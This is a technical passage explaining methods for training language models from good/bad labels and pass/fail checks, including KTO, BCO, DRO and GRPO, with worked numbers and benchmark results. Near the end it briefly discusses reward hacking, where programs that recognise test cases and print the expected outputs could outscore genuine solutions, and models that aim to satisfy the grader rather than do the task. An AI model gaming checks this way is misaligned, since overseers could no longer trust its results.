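Some of the most useful labels concern behaviour an agent should never try, such as driving off a road. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, therefore have the agent generate imaginary trajectories for the user to label. A model of the environment, trained on recorded behaviour, predicts what would happen after each action. The user labels each step good, unsafe or neutral, rather than giving a binary label. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels. Each class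 has a fixed value, and the reward is the average of these values, weighted by the predicted probabilities of the classes.

The algorithm, ReQueST, generates four kinds of trajectory:

- Trajectories on which the networks disagree. For two networks that predict approval rates of 27% and 73%, the measure of disagreement is the same 0.16 bits as in the coffee example.
- Trajectories with the highest predicted reward, which expose false positives before the robot acts on them.
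- Trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which provide examples of unsafe states without the robot having to enter them.
- Trajectories as different as possible from those already labelled. These help early in training, when the networks' disagreement is not yet a good guide to what they have still to learn.

In a two-dimensional navigation task, the resulting reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. Reddy and colleagues' comparison methods recognised none of these states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. However, the environment model had learned from random behaviour, which would be dangerous on a real road. Reddy and colleagues suggest that safe expert demonstrations could replace the random behaviour.

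ReQueST also has to balance how informative its trajectories are against how realistic they are. If it only maximises one of the four criteria, it can produce trajectories that make no sense to the user or could never happen. If it stays too close to recorded behaviour, it misses the unusual cases that make imaginary trajectories useful. A setting controls this balance, but the experiments used simulated users who could label any trajectory correctly, however strange it looked.

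## Fine-tuning language models on desirable and undesirable outputs

The procedure for robots fits a reward function and then searches for a policy. Developers can merge these two learning stages when fine-tuning a language model, because the model assigns a probability to every possible output, and changes in these probabilities can serve as the reward.

### The implied reward

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these. A developer can therefore take any answer y to a prompt x, whoever wrote it, and calculate how probable it is under the model in training, π_θ, and under the reference model, π_ref. The implied reward is the logarithm of the ratio:

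r_θ(x, y) = log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

An answer's implied reward is 0 if training leaves its probability unchanged and 0.69 if training doubles it. Small changes in token probabilities add up over a long answer. If each of 300 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the implied reward is 14.6.

The name comes from the formula, given earlier, for the best policy π* under a penalty of strength β for drifting from the reference model. Solved for the reward, it becomes

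r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Anyone who knows the best policy can thus calculate the reward it maximises, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. A developer can therefore adjust the language model until the rewards it implies fit the labels. The resulting model is already the best policy for those rewards, so the developer needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning stage, in which the model would have to keep generating new outputs.

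Rafailov and colleagues introduced this idea in 2023 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairwise comparisons. DPO puts the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry model and minimises the average of −log σ(βr_θ(x, y_w) − βr_θ(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The unknown term β log Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both answers. With only one labelled answer the term remains, so methods for binary labels have to compare the implied reward with something other than a second answer. They differ mainly in what they use for this comparison.

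### How KTO works

Before designing Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), Ethayarajh and colleagues tried giving each preferred output a reward of +1 and each rejected output a reward of −1. They trained on these rewards with a simplified version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. This method did as well as DPO on six of seven models, but it did much worse on the largest and was sensitive to its settings. They took this as a sign that good/bad labels might be enough if the loss function had the right shape.

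They borrowed the shape from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people judge uncertain gains and losses of money. In this theory people judge an outcome z by its distance from a reference point z₀. Its perceived value is

- (z − z₀)^α for a gain, and
- −λ(z₀ − z)^α for a loss.

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the median values were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With these values, a gain of $100 has a value of 58 and a loss of $100 a value of −129, so the loss matters more than twice as much. A gain of $200 has a value of 106, less than double that of $100, because sensitivity declines with distance from the reference point.

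KTO puts the implied reward in the place of money. It also replaces the power function with the logistic function, because the exponent makes training numerically unstable. The logistic function is likewise steepest at the reference point and flattens out on both sides, at a speed set by β. Instead of a single λ, there is one weight for desirable outputs, λ_D, and another for undesirable ones, λ_U. The loss for one example is

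- λ_D [1 − σ(β(r_θ(x, y) − z₀))] if the label is "good", and
- λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r_θ(x, y)))] if the label is "bad".

Training lowers the loss by raising the implied reward of good outputs above z₀ and pushing that of bad outputs below it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against everything the model might have written. The reference point z₀ is therefore the average implied reward of the model's own answers to the prompt. This average is also the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, a standard measure of how far the model has drifted. Calculating it exactly would require generating many answers at every step, which is slow.

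KTO instead reuses the outputs in the current batch, the handful of examples that the model processes together. It pairs each prompt with the answer to the next one, so a question about descaling a kettle might get an answer about tax, and averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs to get z₀. If the rewards are 5, −2 and 3, z₀ is 2 for the whole batch. If the average is negative, KTO sets z₀ to 0, because the true divergence can't be negative. The correctly matched answers would give a poor estimate, since people often picked them for being especially good or bad.

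The reference point discourages crude solutions. Suppose every good answer in the data opens with a friendly greeting, and the model makes greetings more likely after any prompt. This raises the implied reward of the good answers, but also that of the mismatched ones, so the loss hardly improves. To lower the loss substantially, the model has to learn what makes an answer good for its own prompt.

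### A worked example

Suppose a user marks the answer about descaling a kettle as good. Its implied reward is 12, z₀ is 2, β is 0.1 and both weights are 1. The loss is 1 − σ(0.1 × 10) = 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the user had marked it as bad, the loss would be 0.73.

To reduce the loss, the optimiser changes the model's parameters by an amount proportional to

± λβ σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)) ∇ log π_θ(y|x), where z = r_θ(x, y) − z₀.

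The sign is positive for a good label and negative for a bad one. The update has the same form as the one in COACH, the algorithm for training robots on praise and punishment, with a calculated factor in place of the trainer's feedback. That factor makes KTO's updates shrink when the implied reward is extreme, and the table shows how quickly they shrink.

| Implied reward minus z₀ | Loss if marked good | Loss if marked bad | Update, compared with an example at z₀ |
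|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1% |
| −10 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 79% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 79% |
| 60 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 1% |

A distance of 60 is plausible for a long answer. A 300-token answer reaches it if the probability of each token falls by only 18%.

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so every implied reward is 0 and every example has its full effect. An example can lose its effect later, when training on other examples changes its probability. Suppose a user approves a rude answer by accident. Most rude answers in the data have "bad" labels, so training makes this one less likely too. Once its implied reward is 60 below the reference point, the mistaken label has almost no effect.

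Correct labels can lose their effect in the same way. Suppose most of the answers marked good give a direct solution, while a few rightly explain that the question rests on a mistake. If training on the majority makes such explanations much less likely, the labels that would reverse this start to lose their effect. KTO treats these explanations like the rude answer, because both are labelled "good" but have become unlikely under the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest lowering β and training for longer if this is a concern. With β = 0.01, an example 60 below the reference point still has 92% of the effect of one at the reference point.

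### Unequal numbers of good and bad labels

Pairwise comparisons always contain as many preferred outputs as rejected ones, but binary labels can be very unbalanced. If 1,000 outputs are marked good and 10,000 bad, a model trained with equal weights learns mostly what to avoid. KTO corrects this by weighting each good example by λ_D and each bad one by λ_U. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it usually works best when the total weight of the good examples is between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones. In this example, if λ_U is 1, λ_D would be between 10 and 15.

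The rule gives good outputs slightly more weight than bad ones, the opposite of the loss aversion in prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this is because most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones, and they suggest giving more weight to bad outputs for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

### KTO's experiments

The main experiments, from 2024, used four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The training data came from public collections of comparisons between outputs. DPO used the pairs, and KTO used the same outputs with the preferred one in each pair marked good and the rejected one marked bad. GPT-4 then judged whether each model's answers were better than the good answers in the data.

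After supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn to imitate good answers, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size. Without that stage, KTO was significantly better than DPO on the Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. The DPO models tended to ramble and make up conversations, while KTO kept answers at roughly their original length. The Pythia models showed no significant difference between the two methods.

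Ethayarajh and colleagues had counted on having more labels, so even equal results on the same data were a surprise. They also trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a large set of answers judged by AI, and then ran standard tests on it. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, BIG-Bench Hard of difficult reasoning tasks and MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

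| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
| KTO, one output per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 |
| KTO without z₀ | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 |
| KTO with a straight line in place of σ | 42.0 | 6.1 | 57.3 |

KTO's lead over DPO is large in mathematics and reasoning and negligible on MMLU. The last three rows show what happened when Ethayarajh and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method. Without the reference point, accuracy fell by about 4 points on the two reasoning tests. Replacing σ with log σ, the curve that DPO uses, lowered it by 11.0 and 9.4 points. Under log σ, a "good" label on a very unlikely answer keeps its full effect, so this drop fits the idea that KTO benefits from ignoring mislabelled data,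 but it doesn't prove it because nobody checked which labels were wrong. When a straight line, which never flattens out, replaced σ, the model could no longer do the reasoning tasks.

KTO's performance also depends heavily on its settings. Raising λ_D from 1 to 2 lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 43.0, and raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered it to 45.0. These drops are almost as large as KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO, and the published comparison includes only one version of DPO. The lead is therefore stronger evidence that binary labels can compete with preference comparisons than that KTO is the better algorithm.

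Later tests on newer models also qualify the finding that KTO does not need supervised fine-tuning. Skipping this step made little difference for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it reduced accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard from 32% to 20% but improved the score on a test of general helpfulness.

### Labels made from comparisons

In nearly all of these experiments, the labels came from splitting comparisons between two answers, not from people judging each answer on its own. A label therefore means only that an answer was better or worse than one particular alternative. If a chatbot gives two vague answers about descaling a kettle, the less vague one is labelled "good", even though the person who asked might have marked both bad. KTO might also have worked because the data still contained pairs, since the model sees a good and a bad answer to each prompt.

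Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO needs paired outputs. They randomly discarded up to 90% of the good outputs before training the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which left most bad outputs without a counterpart. With λ_D raised to 13.33, KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the pairs. They also tried keeping only one output per prompt. This halved the UltraFeedback data, and KTO still scored 50.0 on GSM8K. It removed 72% of the data from OpenAssistant, a dataset written and ranked by volunteers. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with KTO on the rest won 63.1% of comparisons with the answers in the data, compared with 65.2% for KTO with all outputs and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error are about 3.7 points, so the last test shows that KTO performed about as well as DPO with much less data, but not that it was better.

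These tests address the objection about hidden pairs but not the one about what the labels mean. Removing one answer from a pair doesn't change how the other got its label. The remaining answer was still labelled by comparison with an alternative, whereas a real user applies her own threshold. Splitting comparisons also balances the labels within each prompt, while real users might approve nearly every answer to an easy question and reject nearly every answer to a hard one.

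### A classifier inside the language model

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, do without prospect theory and treat the problem as ordinary classification. Their method, BCO, uses the same logistic model as before, P(good) = σ(reward − threshold), with the implied reward as the reward. The loss is

- −log σ(βr_θ(x, y) − δ) for a good output, and
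- −log σ(δ − βr_θ(x, y)) for a bad one,

where δ is the reference point. Training the classifier changes the language model itself, since the classifier's score consists of the model's own probabilities.

Jung and colleagues prove that this loss is an upper bound on DPO's. For a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, let a = βr_θ(x, y_w) − δ and b = δ − βr_θ(x, y_l). The two BCO losses add up to

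log(1 + e⁻ᵃ) + log(1 + e⁻ᵇ) = log(1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ + e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ).

DPO's loss for the pair is log(1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾), without the last two terms. Those terms are always positive, so DPO's loss is always smaller than BCO's. Lowering BCO's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on DPO's. This bound is tightest when δ is midway between the two scores.

For example, suppose βr_θ is −1 for the good answer and −3 for the bad one. DPO's loss is 0.13, because the good answer's value is 2 higher. With the reference point δ at 0, BCO's loss is 1.36, mostly from the good answer, whose value is below δ even though it is higher than the bad answer's. With δ = −2, halfway between the two values, BCO's loss falls to 0.63.

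Separately labelled outputs aren't paired, so BCO averages the scores of all good outputs and of all bad outputs and sets δ halfway between the two averages. It updates δ gradually during training. If every prompt has only one output, there is no DPO loss for the theorem to bound, and BCO must use the same δ for easy and hard prompts.

Jung and colleagues object that KTO's reference point, z₀, can't go below 0, although training tends to make the average implied reward of the recorded outputs negative. For example, if training changes the probabilities of two answers from 50% each to 80% and 20%, their implied rewards are 0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22. In one of their runs, z₀ fell to 0 early in training and stayed there. Models trained with KTO also stayed closer to the reference model than those trained with DPO or BCO, which Jung and colleagues take as a sign that the KTO models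 had learned less from the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues had predicted that z₀ would approach 0 if the model had already learned to imitate the good outputs, but they saw this as a chance to save computation by leaving z₀ out.

### BCO against KTO and DPO

Jung and colleagues tested the methods on Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On two sets of split comparisons, KTO generally did worse than DPO, and BCO did about as well as DPO.

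Their third dataset, HelpSteer2, comes closer to real binary labels. It contains helpfulness scores for single answers, most of them to prompts written by real users. Jung and colleagues counted the highest score, 4, as a thumbs-up and everything lower as a thumbs-down. Two answers to the same prompt could therefore both be labelled bad, which is impossible when the labels come from splitting comparisons. BCO did better than DPO on all four models, while KTO did better than DPO only on the two smaller ones. DPO was trained on which of two answers scored higher, which leaves out whether either was good enough.

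They also trained two models that already followed instructions and tested them on public chat benchmarks. The table gives their win rates against a fixed baseline. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | None | 20.9 | 26.9 |
| | DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 |
| | KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 |
| | BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 |
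| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | None | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| | DPO | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| | KTO | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| | BCO | 30.5 | 50.6 |

BCO has the highest score in three of the four comparisons, but the margins of error on Arena-Hard are about 2 points or more. On AlpacaEval, the Qwen model did slightly worse after any of the three kinds of training.

KTO may have been at a disadvantage in these tests. Jung and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for all methods. On the split comparisons it was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a common choice for DPO, but Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at ten times that for KTO. (They had used DPO's rate in their own comparisons, which may have disadvantaged KTO there too.) In HelpSteer2, only 39% of the labels were good. To correct for this, Jung and colleagues trained BCO on the good examples more often, but they report setting KTO's weight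 for bad examples to 1.58, which makes the imbalance worse. The good examples would then have had about 0.4 times the total weight of the bad ones, far below the recommended range of 1 to 1.5 times.

The two teams also disagree about log σ, which made KTO much worse in Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiment but works well in BCO. BCO's reference point, δ, could explain the difference. When Jung and colleagues fixed δ at 0, their classifier did worse than DPO and about as well as KTO. This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because one team measured accuracy on reasoning problems and the other used a language model to choose the better answers.

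### A separate reference point for each prompt

KTO and BCO use the same reference point for every prompt in a batch, although the missing term β log Z(x) differs from prompt to prompt. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, propose learning this term. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), trains a second network to predict a value V(x) for each prompt. Under the best policy, the reward R(x, y) minus V(x) equals βr_θ(x, y) exactly, so DRO minimises the squared difference:

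½ [R(x, y) − V(x) − βr_θ(x, y)]².

The reward can be a score or a binary label, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. Suppose β is 1, and the reference model answers an easy question well 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. The table shows the solution with zero loss.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers before training | 90% | 10% |
| V(x) | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Implied reward of a good answer | 0.07 | 0.84 |
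| Implied reward of a bad answer | −0.93 | −0.16 |
| Good answers after training | 96% | 23% |

Good answers to the easy question are common, so labelling one hardly changes the model, whereas a labelled good answer to the hard question becomes more than twice as likely. The label's effect depends on how well the model usually does, much like an advantage in reinforcement learning.

Using a single value for both questions, such as the average, 0.55, would not work. A good answer to the easy question would have a target implied reward of 0.45, which would raise the share of good answers from 90% to an impossible 142%. The model could only approximate its targets, and it would also learn too little from good answers to the hard question.

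In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting such a value only makes the updates less noisy, because its effect averages out over the model's own outputs. DRO learns from recorded outputs that another model may have written, so a wrong value also pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Richemond and colleagues prove that only the best policy and its values together minimize the loss, provided the data cover every output the reference model could produce. The policy and the values don't have to be learned in any particular order.

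Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO by fine-tuning T5 language models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters on answers from UltraFeedback. Another language model, acting as the judge, chose DRO's answers over KTO's 63.4% of the time with the smaller model and 57.5% with the larger one. They tried three values of β for KTO and used the best, but ran DRO with a default setting.

But DRO learned from numerical scores, while KTO learned only from whether each score was above the average of its batch, so the same answer could be labelled good in one batch and bad in another. Part of DRO's lead may therefore come from the scores, which a developer with only thumbs-up and thumbs-down data wouldn't have.

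A test within DRO gives better evidence for separate values. The smaller model won 72.1% of comparisons with its version before training when it used one value per batch, and 76.6% when it used many. Both setups had the full scores, so the difference can't be due to extra information. The drawback is having to train a second network. Using a single network for both the policy and the values saved computation but reduced the win rate to less than 58%.

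### Diffusion language models

The implied reward requires the probability of a complete answer, which is easy to calculate for a model that writes one token at a time. Diffusion language models instead start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, often many at once. They could fill in the same answer in an enormous number of orders, so its exact probability is infeasible to calculate.

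Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, adapt KTO to diffusion language models. They hide random parts of an answer and use how well the model fills them in to estimate a lower bound on the answer's log probability. The difference between the bounds for the trained model and the reference model replaces the implied reward. These estimates are noisy, so they hide the same parts for both models to cancel some of the noise.

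They also replace KTO's mismatched pairs with the average implied reward of all examples in the batch, which requires no extra computation. This is close to BCO's reference point when good and bad labels are equally common. But if 90% of the outputs are good, with an average implied reward of 2, and the rest average −2, BCO's reference point would be 0, while the batch average would be 1.6. In three tests with different settings, using the batch average instead of no reference point raised the win rate by 5 to 9 points.

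Jindal and colleagues trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The trained model's answers beat the original's 65.9% of the time on one dataset and 62.3% on another, counting ties as half a win. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 79.5% to 82.8%, and other abilities changed little. A version of LLaDA that other researchers had trained on about 350,000 comparisons won 57.2% and 60.3% of the time on the same prompts. But those comparisons came from a different source, so the results don't show that labels are better than pairs. The UltraFeedback labels were again made by splitting comparisons.

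Jindal and colleagues also varied the share of good labels while adjusting the weights to keep the two classes in balance. Removing good examples hurt the model much more than removing bad ones. The weights can restore the total influence of the good examples, but not their lost variety. Rejecting a bad answer also doesn't specify which of many other answers the model should give instead.

### The methods in 2025 and 2026

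In 2026, *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, by Ma, Zhao and colleagues, adapted training on good and bad outputs to individual users. The comparisons between KTO, BCO and DRO do not establish a ranking. Teams proposing competing methods ran the tests in which KTO lost, and KTO's inventors ran the tests in which it beat DPO. The tests used different models, datasets and judges, and the largest model in any of them had 30 billion parameters. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a survey from August 2026, finds a similar problem in research on feedback generally, where it is often unclear how the form of the feedback relates to the training method and the evaluation.

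According to Jung and colleagues, the main limitation of their work is the lack of benchmarks with real binary labels. Until the methods are tested on labels that people gave to single answers, developers have only indirect evidence for choosing between them. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback is binary, especially if one label is much more common than the other. They expect DPO to do better when the data are comparisons with few errors and contradictions.

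The experiments also provide little evidence about how these methods compare with online reinforcement learning, in which the model receives feedback on new answers as it generates them. KTO, BCO and DRO all learned from a fixed set of outputs. As the model changes, it may start to write answers unlike any in that set, with no labels to show whether they are good. Jung and colleagues left PPO, an online method, out of their comparison because two studies from 2024 had already found that online methods do better than those that learn from fixed data.

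## Reinforcement learning from pass/fail outcomes

KTO, BCO and DRO learn from outputs that already have labels. If a program can label outputs within seconds, a language model can instead generate new outputs throughout training and get a label for each one. The program, or checker, returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

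In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) reduce the many versions of this training to one loop. The model attempts a task x several times, and the checker labels each attempt. The algorithm gives each attempt y a weight based on the labels and changes the model's parameters by the weighted average of ∇ log π(y|x), the direction that makes attempt y more likely. The versions differ mainly in how they choose the weights.

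### Raising the pass rate

The pass rate p is the total probability that the model assigns to all the answers that pass. In the simplest version of the loop, a pass has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 0. Since ∇ log π equals ∇π/π, the average update is

Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇p,

where both sums run over the answers that pass. On average, the update therefore moves the parameters in the direction that raises the pass rate fastest. Failures lose probability because all the probabilities must add up to 1.

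Subtracting the pass rate p from every label makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average. A pass then has an advantage of 1 − p and a failure has an advantage of −p, so a pass on a hard task counts for more than a pass on an easy one.

Reinforcement learning from pass/fail outcomes doesn't work if the model never passes. Davis and Recht point out that refining the algorithm won't help if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

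### Weights within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its reasoning model R1, adds one more step. It has the model attempt each task several times, subtracts the group's average label from each label and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a share p of the attempts pass, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the weights are then

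- √((1 − p)/p) for a pass, and
- −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure.

If one attempt in eight passes, that attempt gets a weight of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. The seven failures together have the same total weight as the one pass, with the opposite sign.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the whole group's update equals the standard deviation of its rewards times the difference between two directions: the average direction that makes the passes more likely, minus the same average for the failures. The table also shows the size of the update in Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

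| Passes out of 8 | Weight of a pass | Weight of a failure | Size of update, GRPO | Size of update, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The division makes very hard and very easy tasks count for more. Davis and Recht show that with large groups GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over all tasks, instead of the average pass rate p. Raising a task's pass rate by one percentage point then counts five times as much at 1% or 99% as at 50%. A method that trains only on the passes, giving each task the same total weight, maximises roughly the average of log p, so the same gain counts 50 times as much at 1% as at 50%. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer either function to p itself. A model that could learn to solve every task would end up with the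 same pass rates under all three.

Mroueh proves that GRPO raises the pass rate above that of the reference model, provided the reference model sometimes passes. The proof assumes that each round of training finds the best policy under the usual penalty β for drifting from the reference model. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the log-odds of passing after each round are

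log-odds of the reference model + 1/(β√(p(1 − p))),

where p is the pass rate before the round. If the reference model passes 12.5% of the time and β is 1, the pass rate jumps to 75%, falls back to 59% and settles at 51%. With β = 0.5, it approaches 100%.

### Groups in which every label is the same

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every label equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from the group. This is saturation again, but now at both high and low pass rates. For a task with pass rate p, the probability of such a group is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1% at a pass rate of 50%, 34% at 12.5% and 66% at 5%. Bay and Yearick put the average probability at 44% for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded pass rates.

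*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose labels are all the same and keeps sampling tasks until the batch is full of groups with mixed labels. In its experiments, the model reached the same performance in less time than without dynamic sampling. But the extra attempts can take a lot of compute. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating up to nine times more samples per batch, including usable groups that didn't fit and that its developers saved for the next batch. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, after which training with dynamic sampling did worse than training without it.

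*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such problems. On hard tasks, dynamic sampling raises the average penalty for a failure much more than the average reward for a pass. Suppose the pass rate is 5% and each group has eight attempts. When one attempt fails, the other seven also fail 70% of the time, and GRPO gives every attempt in such a group a weight of 0. Dynamic sampling discards these groups, which makes the average penalty for the remaining failures 3.3 times as large. The average weight of a pass hardly changes, because a pass is almost never in a group where every attempt passes. Within each remaining group, however, the passes and failures still have equal total weight.

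Discarding groups also removes many of the hardest tasks, which may be the ones a developer most wants the model to learn. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives harder tasks more attempts instead. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a 50% pass rate, a group of 11 attempts achieves 95% of the average update of a very large group, but at a 5% pass rate this takes 69 attempts.

Other developers select tasks by difficulty. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, keep a task only if its current pass rate p lies in a middle range, such as 20% to 80%. They argue that the distance between the current model and its best policy is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), a bound that is largest at a pass rate of 50%. The bound approximates the distance well only when the drift penalty β is large. For β = 0.1 and a pass rate of 50%, their exact formula gives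 a distance of 4.3, well below the claimed minimum of 12.5. At a pass rate of 10%, the distance rises to 6.7. With a weak penalty, hard tasks therefore leave more room for improvement than this bound implies.

The experiments support filtering more clearly than the theory does. Bae and colleagues report average gains across five mathematics benchmarks of 4.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. Choosing tasks once, before training, was less reliable. It raised the smaller model's average from 26.3% to 28.4% when a stronger model rated the tasks' difficulty, but brought no gain when the smaller model rated them itself before training.

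A model's pass rates change as it learns, so a fixed selection of tasks goes out of date. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the tasks again between the main stages of training and removing those that have become too easy. When nearly all attempts pass, according to the report, the checker's errors can dominate what the model learns. For example, if all eight answers are correct but the checker rejects one because of its formatting, GRPO gives that correct answer a weight of −2.65.

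### Learning only from passes or only from failures

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model only on its passes, with a reward of +1, and another only on its failures, with a reward of −1.

Learning from a pass and learning from a failure affect the other options differently. Suppose a model starts a solution with algebra 50% of the time, with a drawing 30% of the time and with a guess 20% of the time, and both algebra and drawings lead to the right answer. These probabilities come from adjustable scores, one for each option. If algebra passes, the update raises its score by 0.25 and lowers the scores for drawing and guessing by 0.15 and 0.10. This makes drawing less likely, even though it also works. If a guess fails, the update lowers its score by 0.16 and raises those for algebra and drawing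 by 0.10 and 0.06. Both working methods become more likely, and algebra, which the model already favoured, gains more.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on 7,500 problems with eight attempts each. They then measured the share of test problems it solved at least once in a given number of attempts. The test problems included AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems.

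| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Passes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with passes weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on failures worked nearly as well as GRPO for a single attempt. With 256 attempts it did better than GRPO, because the model kept a variety of approaches. Training only on passes made the model concentrate on a few solutions, and given enough attempts it solved fewer problems than before training. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are small, since 6.6 points is two problems.

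In the experiments by Jindal and colleagues described earlier, removing good examples hurt a diffusion model much more than removing bad ones. That model learned from a fixed set of answers, some of which it might never have written itself. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the model already solved most problems correctly, so it could improve by dropping its mistakes, which they describe as refining existing knowledge. When a model nearly always fails a task, most alternatives to a failed attempt are also wrong, so rejecting one failure mainly makes other failures more likely.

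Models also learn more from some failures than from others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret (2025) that near misses provide a much stronger signal than random wrong answers. It therefore trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, and the main model learns from those.

### Lucky answers

A checker that tests only the final answer gives the same label to sound reasoning and to reasoning with two errors that cancel out. Every step of an attempt also receives the same weight, which is another instance of the credit assignment problem.

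*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that GRPO nevertheless favours sound reasoning on average, as long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. If these probabilities are a and b, and a share s of the attempts are sound, the average weight of a sound attempt in a large group is

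(1 − s)(a − b) / √(p(1 − p)).

Suppose 5% of attempts use sound reasoning and pass 90% of the time, while the rest use unsound reasoning and pass 30% of the time. The overall pass rate is then 33%, and 86% of the passes come from unsound reasoning. Even so, sound attempts have an average weight of +1.21 and unsound ones −0.06, because unsound attempts pass slightly less often than the average attempt.

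The theorem also shows that training favours the unsound method if b is greater than a. This could happen if programs that recognise the test cases and print the expected results pass more often than programs that solve the problem.

### Doing the task or satisfying the grader

A pass doesn't show whether a model was trying to do what its developers wanted or to earn a reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both aims lead to the same outputs and labels, so the labels can't favour one over the other.

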